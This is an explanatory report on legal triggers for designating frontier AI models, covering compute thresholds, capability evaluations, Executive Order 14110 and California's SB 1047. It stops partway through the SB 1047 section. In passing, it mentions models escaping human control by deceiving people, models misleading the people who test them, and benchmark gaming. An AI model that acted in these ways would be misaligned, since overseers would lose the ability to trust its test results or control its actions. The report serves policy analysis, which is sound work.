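# Capability-Based Designation of Frontier and Systemic-Risk AI Models

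## What it means to regulate a model by what it can do

Capability-based designation imposes extra legal duties on developers of artificial intelligence models based on what those models can do. Legislators write a condition into the law, called a trigger, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A designation is an official decision that a particular model belongs to the regulated class. If a model meets the trigger, its developer's extra duties may include testing it for dangers and reporting serious incidents.

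Most laws so far have instead relied on triggers based on what went into the model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model is highly capable once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Input-based triggers are easier to apply, but even their defenders mostly treat the input as a proxy for capability or risk. The dispute is therefore largely about whether regulators do better with a rough measure of what they care about or an accurate measure of something that only correlates with it.

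If legislators define the models they regulate too broadly, fairly benign models face unnecessary regulation, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out. If the definition is too narrow, dangerous models escape scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, calls these errors false positives and false negatives and notes that people differ on which they would rather accept.

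### Compute, benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training runs data through this structure and adjusts the parameters to improve the outputs. The long first stage, pre-training, gives the model broad knowledge from enormous amounts of text and other material. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses.

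Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations (not to be confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed). Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, 5,000 such chips would take ten or eleven weeks to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time would cost roughly $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and $70 million for 10²⁶, excluding staff and experiments.

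A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. MMLU, for example, consists of roughly undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law. Leading models now score over 90% on it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Scores that high leave little room to tell leading models apart, which is a problem for anyone who wants to write a benchmark into a statute.

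A dangerous-capability evaluation is narrower. It tests whether a model can help with, or carry out, a specified serious harm. An evaluator might give an AI agent real software and count how many of the security flaws it finds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an agent found 77% of them. A legal conclusion would need much more than that figure, because defenders look for flaws too and the percentage does not measure how much easier a real attack has become.

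The result also depends on how much effort the tester puts into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and extra training to bring out a model's full ability. The same report gives an illustration with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that answered immediately said "sugar cube". A reasoning system, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, considered a pencil and a candle before correctly choosing the coffee bean. Those were different systems, but a similar gap can appear within one model, depending on whether the tester lets it reason at length. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to apply fine-tuning and other enhancements before they test, because changes made after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

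### Four kinds of trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful overview of the options. In September 2024, the month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three senior academics and policy figures to convene a group on how the state should govern AI. The group's report takes no position on any particular bill, and defines a threshold as a simple decision rule: anything above a set value of some quantity gets more scrutiny than anything below it. It sorts these quantities into four kinds, each with a precedent outside AI.

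| Kind of trigger | Possible use for AI | Precedent elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Developer size | Lighter duties for companies with few employees | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs |
| Training inputs | Duties above a set amount of compute or money | The US Clean Air Act requires permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
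| Model capability | Duties above a set score on a test of finding software flaws | US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, as measured in a laboratory |
| Downstream impact | Duties above a set number of commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

Their default advice is to match the trigger to the purpose. A rule meant to spare start-ups should use company size, while one meant to stop people misusing a particular ability should test for that ability. This counts against using developer size as a safety trigger, because the Chinese company DeepSeek built highly influential models with a small organisation, and a head-count rule could cover a huge firm from another industry that is only trying AI out. Impact is a difficult trigger to use because nobody knows it until after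 release, and the developer of a model that anyone can download may never know it.

That leaves inputs and capability, and Bommasani and colleagues raise three practical considerations for choosing between them. One is when the quantity becomes known. Developers can estimate compute before training, for their own budgets, but they can't test a model until it exists. It is hard to require good practice in choosing training data if developers learn only after training that the requirement applies to them. Another consideration is how difficult the quantity is to measure, including whether people agree on the method. Compute is easier to measure than capability, and there is more agreement on how to do it.

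Outsiders can check a model's capabilities more easily than one might expect. Anyone with access to the model can rerun an evaluation, whereas checking a compute figure may require someone to monitor the developer's chips. An earlier AI rule in New York shows why outside checks matter. It left companies to determine for themselves whether it covered them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite it as a case of "widespread null compliance".

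They conclude that legislators should not use training compute alone, and that it may work best as an initial filter, an easy way to identify developers who warrant a closer look. They call triggers based on risk evaluations promising, but leave open which evaluations are reliable enough to use in law. Some commenters on their draft called compute thresholds necessary and others wanted a firmer dismissal of them, but everyone who addressed the subject granted that the thresholds have significant flaws. They want legislators to provide for replacing whichever metric they choose, as well as for updating the number.

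### Why legislators count operations

Heim and Koessler give the fullest defence of compute thresholds, and they claim less for them than critics sometimes suggest. A developer can calculate training compute cheaply from the model's specifications or from records of chip use. Because large training runs cost millions of dollars and are carefully planned, the developer also has a good estimate before the run begins, early enough to secure the model against theft. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can confirm the usage without seeing the model's design or data. And because using more compute costs more money, a high threshold exempts most small firms and university groups.

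They also argue that a developer who cuts training compute without changing its methods gets a weaker model, so staying under a compute threshold means giving up some capability. A developer facing a benchmark threshold, however, might be able to lower the model's score on that benchmark while leaving its abilities more or less intact.

The defence rests on an indirect link between compute and danger. More compute lowers a model's loss (roughly, its error in predicting data), and researchers describe this fairly regular relationship with scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Because each of these links is loose, Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They would use it to decide which models regulators look at, and use evaluations to decide most of what the developer must then do.

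One advantage of compute is that outsiders could verify it, but governments have not yet built the systems to do so. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that all of them relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

### How capable models stay under the line

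The link between compute and capability has loosened in several ways, the oldest of which is technical progress. Developers keep finding better algorithms and, perhaps more importantly, better training data, so the same ability takes less compute each year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of the annual reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold, but acknowledges that the evidence is shoddy. It also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the much older GPT-3. A compute trigger would treat the two models alike because they took the same amount of training compute, even though gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU.

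If the compute needed for a given ability fell 10-fold a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ next year. Barnett infers that governments would have to lower a compute threshold if dangerous models became trainable beneath it. But Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise it, because cheaper chips let more small developers cross the threshold and experience may show that models just above it are harmless. It isn't clear in advance whether the threshold should go up or down.

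Reinforcement learning suddenly weakened the relationship between training compute and capability. In this kind of post-training, the developer rewards a model for good outputs, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers until recently typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, new techniques made extra post-training effective enough to cut pre-training roughly 10-fold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $2 million of post-training on top of $20 million of pre-training matches what used to take $2 million on top of $200 million. OpenAI's GPT-5, which resulted from this change, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and outperformed it on many useful tasks. These are rough estimates, and Epoch AI expected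 OpenAI to return to larger training runs, so the case is better evidence that compute and capability are loosely related than that they are unrelated. The change does make outdated Heim and Koessler's 2024 recommendation to count only pre-training compute, which they made partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1%.

Distillation raises a different problem, which is how to count training compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early language model made this way, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the compute. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it spreads existing capabilities to other models. The question is whether the student's total should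 include the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI raises the same question about larger models that generate training data for smaller ones, and leaves it open. If the teacher's compute is excluded, a very able student can fall far below the threshold.

Finally, a model can gain ability after training is over. A user or company can let it reason for longer, sample many answers and pick the best, or wrap it in software that gives it tools and memory. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that the EU, US and UK compute thresholds do not address inference, the running of a finished model. In Ansari's illustration, which is not based on a measured case, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold, if the model does more computation at the time of use. Someone must then pay for that extra computation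 at every use. Barnett notes that if dangerous levels of inference computation require large clusters of chips, governments that already monitor such clusters may still be able to monitor this use.

Ansari's conclusion is close to California's, that compute thresholds remain a useful pre-screen but are insufficient by themselves. Ansari also rates twenty ways of governing models in use and finds that commercial technology already supports fifteen of them. One of the fifteen is reporting capability evaluations, but Ansari classes today's version as descriptive. The provider reports that it ran a test and what the result was, and no independent party attests to the report.

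Compute thresholds can also cover too many models. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute than most leading models of its time but did not clearly outperform the best of them. EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed US cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP on November 30, 2026. He said the cutoff was about 100 times below the compute used for leading models and could raise costs for smaller developers.

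Capability is still not an easy replacement. A trigger based on general ability can miss a specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, that does poorly on general benchmarks but is dangerous in its own field. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests separate thresholds for specific risks to deal with this. Definitions that compare models with each other can also miss dangerous ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so hardly any new model would qualify if progress stalled. A fixed standard has the opposite problem, because a test that covers a handful of companies when a law passes could soon cover a great many people. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* finds that frontier abilities tend to reach freely available models that run on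 a personal computer in less than a year.

Four questions are worth asking about any of these laws. What does someone have to measure, and against what standard? Does the developer, a regulator or an outside expert judge the result? When do they judge it? And what can the developer do if the answer is wrong? The timing matters because a developer can plan for a duty it foresees before training but can do much less about one that arrives after release. A company wrongly placed in the class has good reason to object, but one whose dangerous model was wrongly left out does not, so the second mistake is likely to come to light only if somebody else has the power to look for it.

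## Executive Order 14110 and its definition of dual-use foundation models

The United States government first tried to single out AI models by their abilities with Executive Order 14110 (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on October 30. The Federal Register published it two days later. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it without one.

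Biden's order defined a class of "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks, and "dual-use" is an older term for technology with both civilian and military applications. The definition was based on what a model could do, but the order separately set training-compute thresholds that determined which developers had to report to the government.

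### The five elements of the definition

Four of the five elements describe a general type of model. It is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and applies across a wide range of contexts. It also generally uses self-supervision, which means it learns from patterns in the data, for instance by predicting the next word of a text, without people labelling each example. The leading chatbots of 2023 probably fitted this description, but so did models that nobody thought especially dangerous.

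The fifth element therefore had to do most of the sorting. It covers a model that shows "high levels of performance", or "could be easily modified" to show them, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, economic security, or public health and safety. The order gives three examples of how a model might do this:

- It makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
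- It enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets.
- It makes it possible to escape human control or oversight by deceiving people or hiding what is going on.

Other dangerous tasks could count too, because the list is only illustrative.

The clause on easy modification addresses the elicitation problem. A model might do badly on a test of hacking and then do well after a little extra training on hacking data, so under this definition the developer couldn't rely on the first result. But the order doesn't specify how much work counts as "easy", or whether the person doing it is an amateur or a specialist with a large budget. It also sets no standard for "high levels of performance", so it is unclear whether a model would qualify if it were far better than a layperson at finding software flaws but far worse than a professional.

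The three examples would also need quite different tests. To test whether a model lowers the barrier to making a weapon, an evaluator has to compare what non-experts achieve with and without it, and the result depends on what else they are allowed to use. Finding software flaws is easier to score. Deception is probably the hardest to test, since a model that is good at it might also mislead the people running the test.

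A model meets the definition even if its developer provides technical safeguards to stop users from exploiting the dangerous abilities. For example, a model that can give a novice working instructions for a nerve agent is still a dual-use foundation model if its developer has trained it to refuse. The definition is therefore based on the model's underlying ability, not on the risk to the public from the product as sold. This makes practical sense because users find ways around refusals, and a thief who steals the model can remove them.

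The definition also specifies no test, passing score or assessor. As the Institute for Law and AI points out in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, nobody could objectively determine whether a model met it.

### How compute decided who had to report

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing "potential" dual-use foundation models, or showed that they intended to. The word "potential" let the government ask about training runs before they finished.

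Developers had to report three kinds of information:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they secured them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities

The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance for the red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to give the government the results of any tests they had run on certain subjects, including biological weapons, software flaws and a model's ability to copy itself. They didn't need the government's permission to train or release a model.

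Biden told Commerce to define the "technical conditions" that would bring a model under this duty and to update them regularly. In the meantime, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene or protein sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. A cluster at the order's reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would need about twelve days at its full theoretical speed to perform 10²⁶ operations.

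For reporting purposes, the compute limits replaced the definition. A developer would have had to report a harmless model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations, but not one just under that limit that was excellent at designing weapons. A model trained mostly on protein sequences could exceed the biological limit of 10²³ operations but may not satisfy the definition, which requires broad data and a wide range of uses. At the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10²³ operations would cost only about $70,000, which a university laboratory could afford.

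The order also used computing power as a stand-in for capability in its provisions on foreign customers of American cloud companies. It sought to make those companies report when a foreign customer trained a large model with capabilities that could help in malicious cyber activity. Until the Commerce Department set technical criteria for such models, a model qualified if its training required more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a sufficiently large computing cluster.

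"Technical conditions" is a broad phrase, and Commerce could perhaps have used it to add a capability test later. But in 2023 it would have had little basis for designing one. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper published that July, found no sign that any broadly capable model yet had sufficiently dangerous capabilities, so there was no known dangerous model to calibrate a test against.

### Where 10²⁶ came from

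*Frontier AI Regulation* had already suggested 10²⁶ operations in an appendix as an example of a simple compute limit. The paper also described an alternative closer to a capability-based trigger. Once regulators had shown that a particular model lacked dangerous abilities, they could exempt every model they expected to perform worse. The regulated group would shrink as regulators learned more. A fixed compute limit does not adjust in this way, and the paper acknowledged that models below it would become more likely to be dangerous over time.

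Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, gave the figure to the Senate on September 19, 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), Alstott, who had previously worked at the White House, testified that developers of powerful models should have to protect them from theft, and that the requirement could start above 10²⁶ operations. He explained that this number was several times larger than any previous AI system, which makes it a marker for the next generation of models. He did not derive it from a measured level of danger.

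RAND's part in drafting the order is disputed. In a hostile letter to RAND, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for the section containing the reporting duty. A RAND spokesperson said the contribution was initial recommendations for some provisions. The senator also exaggerated in claiming that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessments of frontier models and the possibility of holding back unsafe ones, and the reporting duty included neither.

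Even supporters of the figure defended it modestly. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, calls the operation count "sort of the best thing we have". The same article quotes Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, as finding "no clear scientific support" for using such measures as a proxy for risk. These views are compatible, because the count could be the best measure available in 2023 and still have little evidence behind it.

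### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security began by sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president gather information about whether American industry can support national defence.

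In September 2024 the bureau published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) to turn the survey into regular reporting. The rule repeats the order's definition almost word for word, including the three examples and the treatment of safeguards. But a company would have to notify the bureau if it conducted, or planned to conduct within six months, "any AI model training run" above 10²⁶ operations, without first having to decide whether the model was dangerous.

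| What the limit covers | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Network speed within a computing cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Theoretical speed of a cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |

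The definition would have mattered only after a company notified the bureau. The bureau would then have sent the company questions about its dual-use foundation models, their security and their red-teaming results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. At that point, the developer might have had to consider whether its model fit the definition's capability wording. Even if it decided the model didn't, the bureau could still have asked about other national security risks.

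Notifications were due every quarter. One filed on April 15, for example, had to include everything planned until October 15. A company that dropped below the limits had to keep confirming this for seven quarters.

The rule set out how to count operations. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, and the bureau specified that this counts as two operations. Without that instruction, two companies could have reported figures for the same training run that differed by a factor of two. The rule defined training to include pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It didn't specify whether developers had to add up the compute from separate stages, which would have become a serious question once post-training used more compute.

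The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits for models or clusters, and that the 10²⁶ limit was above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. That is a small burden for a company that can afford such a training run, so wrongly including a harmless model would have done little damage.

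The bigger problem was that the rule could miss a dangerous model. It had no procedure for adding an individual model that fell below the compute threshold, however alarming its test results. The Department of Commerce could only change the technical conditions for all models. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold also could not get an exemption by proving that the model was harmless. The only thing left to dispute was the calculation of training compute, which developers did themselves.

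### Revocation and the 2026 order

Commerce had not finalised the rule by mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. A further order, published in the Federal Register (2025), directed officials to review all actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order. The capability definition was in force for less than fifteen months and never determined on its own who had to report.

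The 10²⁶ figure lasted longer, partly because California's legislators had already used it in SB 1047. Federal policy returned to sorting models by capability in June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs agencies to develop classified benchmarks of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes the designation, and the order sets no compute threshold.

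The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. The orders overlap most clearly on cyberattacks, one of the three examples in the 2023 definition. The other two, weapons and loss of human control, are not part of the 2026 designation. The consequences of designation also differ. Under the 2026 order, developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the order expressly rules out using this scheme to create a mandatory licence.

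Trump's order, unlike Biden's, uses a measurement of ability to decide a model's status, but developers can't see that measurement. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a company can decline to share its model but not the label, which rests on a benchmark it can neither see nor contest. The order softens this a little by allowing developers to ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold, and agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate".

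A company can therefore get some warning by asking, but it cannot work out its position privately. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported in August that the thresholds and the list of covered models were still unknown to the public and much of the industry, and that only a handful of companies had been present when officials discussed the framework. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed the covered models among the things outsiders did not know.

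## California's SB 1047: the hazardous-capability test and its removal

Less than two weeks after the Commerce Department sent out its survey under Executive Order 14110, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which went much further. The bill would have required developers of very large AI models to guard against catastrophic misuse and allowed the state to sue those who didn't. Under early versions, a developer could avoid most of these duties by ruling out that its model had certain dangerous abilities, which the bill called hazardous capabilities.

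Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August 2024, according to FastDemocracy's record of its progress, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In the final version, a model's abilities still affected what its developer would have to do, but no longer affected whether the bill applied. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, objecting that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models.

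| Text of 2024 | Models covered | Way out for a harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| February 7 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar benchmark performance or general capability | "Positive safety determination" |
| March 20 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar benchmark performance | The same, with relief for honest mistakes |
| April 16 | Unchanged | "Limited duty exemption" |
| June 5 | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute | Limited duty exemption |
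| June 20 | The same, plus covered models that someone fine-tunes with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | None |
| Final, August | The same, but the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million | None |

### Which models the March text covered

Under the March 20 text, a model was "covered" if it met either of two conditions. The first was training compute above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. The second was meant for models that matched the ability of such models with less compute. It applied if a model, given its training compute, could reasonably be expected to perform at least as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) based this comparison on "benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models.

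Wiener's case for the compute condition appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March text. The largest models at the time had probably used about 10²⁵ operations in training. Safety tests suggested that they lacked hazardous capabilities but showed warning signs, so nobody could rule out such capabilities in the next generation without testing it. On this account, 10²⁶ operations was a reason to start testing a model rather than evidence that it was dangerous.

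The bill included the benchmark condition because developers keep learning to do more with less compute. The committee accepted that aim but found the wording unclear, and asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". The version Wiener introduced in February, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had referred that question to industry best practices and standard-setting organisations, but the March text dropped this. The February version also covered a model that fell short on a particular benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability". That would have made it harder for a developer to avoid coverage by having its model do badly on one test, but it would also have made it harder for an honest developer to know whether its model was covered.

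If the largest models had used about 10²⁵ operations, there was also no known model above 10²⁶ for the comparison. A developer would have had to estimate how well both its own untrained model and a hypothetical one would perform. The text didn't specify how well designed the hypothetical model should be, although two models with the same compute can differ a lot.

Because the comparison was fixed to 2024, the benchmark condition would have applied to cheaper models each year. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls 10-fold a year. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could match a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁴, at a cost of about $700,000 at the chip prices Heim and Koessler assumed. The cost would be about $17.5 million at one end of Epoch AI's range and $28,000 at the other. These figures are only illustrations, but they show why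 a small company might worry about the bill even though it didn't mention small companies. Cloud providers had a related problem, since the bill required them to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model.

### The four harms

The March text defined a hazardous capability as a covered model's capability to enable any of four kinds of harm "in a way that would be significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model:

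- mass casualties from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million of damage or more, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity

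An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it. This elicitation rule was stricter than the one in Biden's order, which covered modifications only if someone could make them "easily". SB 1047 put no limit on the experts' budget. A developer also had to consider what would happen if someone gave the model new tools, connected it to other software or removed its safeguards.

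The dollar figures made the definition look more precise than it was. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that $500 million was a remarkably high figure and would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. This seems right, because a test can show that a model breaks into a simulated power company, but the damage from a real attack depends on which company it is, how quickly staff respond and who is using the model. The institute wanted to drop the figure for cyberattacks and autonomous crime. That would have made the test easier to apply, but the definition would also have covered much less serious abilities.

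The definition also applied only to covered models. A small model that could help a novice make a pathogen didn't have a hazardous capability in the bill's sense, because it wasn't a covered model. Hazardous capability therefore determined whether the developer of a covered model could qualify for an exemption, but it could never bring another model under the bill.

### The positive safety determination, step by step

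The way out was a "positive safety determination". Under the March text, it worked like this:

1. Before training a covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. It had to leave a reasonable margin for safety, allow for later modifications and take account of official guidance and industry best practice.
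2. If it could, it sent a certificate giving its reasons to the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office. It signed under penalty of perjury, and was then free of most of the bill's duties.
3. If it couldn't, it could still train the model, unless there was an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, would use a hazardous capability to cause one of the listed harms. But first it had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to specify tests, and the results that would be good enough to rule out a hazardous capability.
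4. After training, the developer tested the model. If it could now make the determination, it certified its methods and results to the Division and dropped most of the remaining duties.
5. If it still couldn't, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place before releasing the model. It could not release the model at all if an unreasonable risk remained. It also had to certify its compliance every year.

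Developers would have had difficulty completing the first step for a model that didn't exist yet, so the bill let them use a comparison. A developer could make the determination if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model already known to be safe, and have no greater general capability. The safe model could be another model with a positive safety determination, or a model outside the bill that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities.

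This exemption would have left most of the testing to the leading developers. Once one of them had tested and cleared a model, developers of weaker models could have relied on the result. *Frontier AI Regulation* had suggested a similar exemption, but one that regulators would grant. If the leading developer's tests had missed an ability, every developer that relied on them would have made the same mistake. A single noisy result could also have disqualified a weaker model, since the model had to score lower on every benchmark.

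A developer that wrongly cleared its model in good faith still counted as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had the required safeguards. This relief was new in the March text. It would have helped with mistakes found quickly, but users often discover what a model can do months after its release.

An unreasonable determination, meaning one that ignored foreseeable risks or weaknesses in the tests, had no such protection. The bill's April 16 text counted a problem as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, a government standards body, or a testing organisation cited by that body had identified it by the time of release. This gave developers a strong reason to follow each other's safety research, although a company can't easily know what a competitor has found and kept private.

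Developers assessed their own models and didn't need the Division's approval. They could submit a certificate issued after training as late as 30 days after the public had started using the model. The Division could advise the state's Attorney General, who could sue the developer. A developer would have found out for certain whether its determination was reasonable only if somebody sued it. In the March text, the civil penalty was up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

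### From determination to exemption

The April 16 text renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional, providing that a developer "may", rather than must, consider before training whether its model qualified. A developer that chose not to had to follow the safeguards. The threat of perjury now applied to the certificate after training and the annual certificates, as well as the one before training.

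The California Legislature's June 5 text lowered the standard of proof. A developer now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model didn't have a hazardous capability, whereas the earlier text had required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. The new text said that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". This was a sensible change, since no test can prove that a model lacks an ability.

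The June text also changed the baseline for measuring danger. Before June, the test was how much harder the harm would be to cause if nobody had any covered model. Under the June text, it was how much harder the harm would be to cause without a covered model that failed to qualify for the exemption, so exempt models became part of the baseline. This makes sense if someone intent on harm could use one of those models instead. But the baseline could rise a little with each exempt model. Several generations of models might each add too little danger to count, even though the last was far more dangerous than anything available before the first.

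### "Or similar performance" becomes "and more than $100 million"

The same June text deleted the benchmark condition, which had been one of two alternative ways for a model to be covered. A model was now covered only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and that compute cost more than $100 million.

A developer could work out before training whether it would exceed the cost limit by multiplying its planned compute by the average market price of cloud computing. Using market prices meant that a company that owned its chips couldn't get under the limit by reporting its own lower costs. The first version of the rule used the price "at the time of training", and later versions changed this to the start of training so that a price rise partway through wouldn't matter. The developer still had some room for judgement, because it made the calculation itself and cloud computing has no single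 price, but it had much less than under the benchmark condition.

The $100 million condition may have been the stricter one from the beginning. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶. If the price of computing halved, it would buy about 2.9 × 10²⁶. The bill also raised the dollar figure each year in line with consumer prices, which usually rise, while the price of computing usually falls. Over time, the old rule would have covered models that were increasingly weak compared with the best, while the new one would have let increasingly capable models fall outside it.

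Wiener made the change to address concerns from industry groups, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had complained in the spring that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant. Startups have particular reason to want a clear limit, because they may have no AI lawyers or safety team to estimate how their next model will score, but they know whether they are about to spend $100 million.

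Developers who publish their models' weights had a further reason for concern. Once the weights are public, developers can't withdraw a model or control what others do with it, so they could do little if the model later turned out to have been covered all along. Rob Sherman, a vice-president at Meta, told legislators that the bill would endanger open models that startups rely on and would depend on "standards that do not exist" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

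The bill's sponsors replied, in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that a developer could openly release any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. That is a good answer to the claim that the bill banned open models, but it doesn't help a small developer that wants to know in advance whether it must test.

Supporters of the bill disagreed about the new definition. Some thought it was a serious retreat because the bill would not cover a cheap model that became as capable as an expensive one. Others had already preferred a plain compute limit because they thought benchmarks were too easy to manipulate. They also expected dangerous abilities to appear first in the most expensive models, which the bill would still cover.

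The danger would probably appear first in expensive models, which would give legislators some warning. But Epoch AI estimates that freely available models tend to catch up in less than a year, and a legislature may need longer than that to pass a law.

### Why the Assembly removed the exemption

After the June 5 changes, the bill still had a capability test, because a developer of a covered model could claim the exemption. On June 18, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection voted for amendments that removed the test. Its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives two reasons for the removal.

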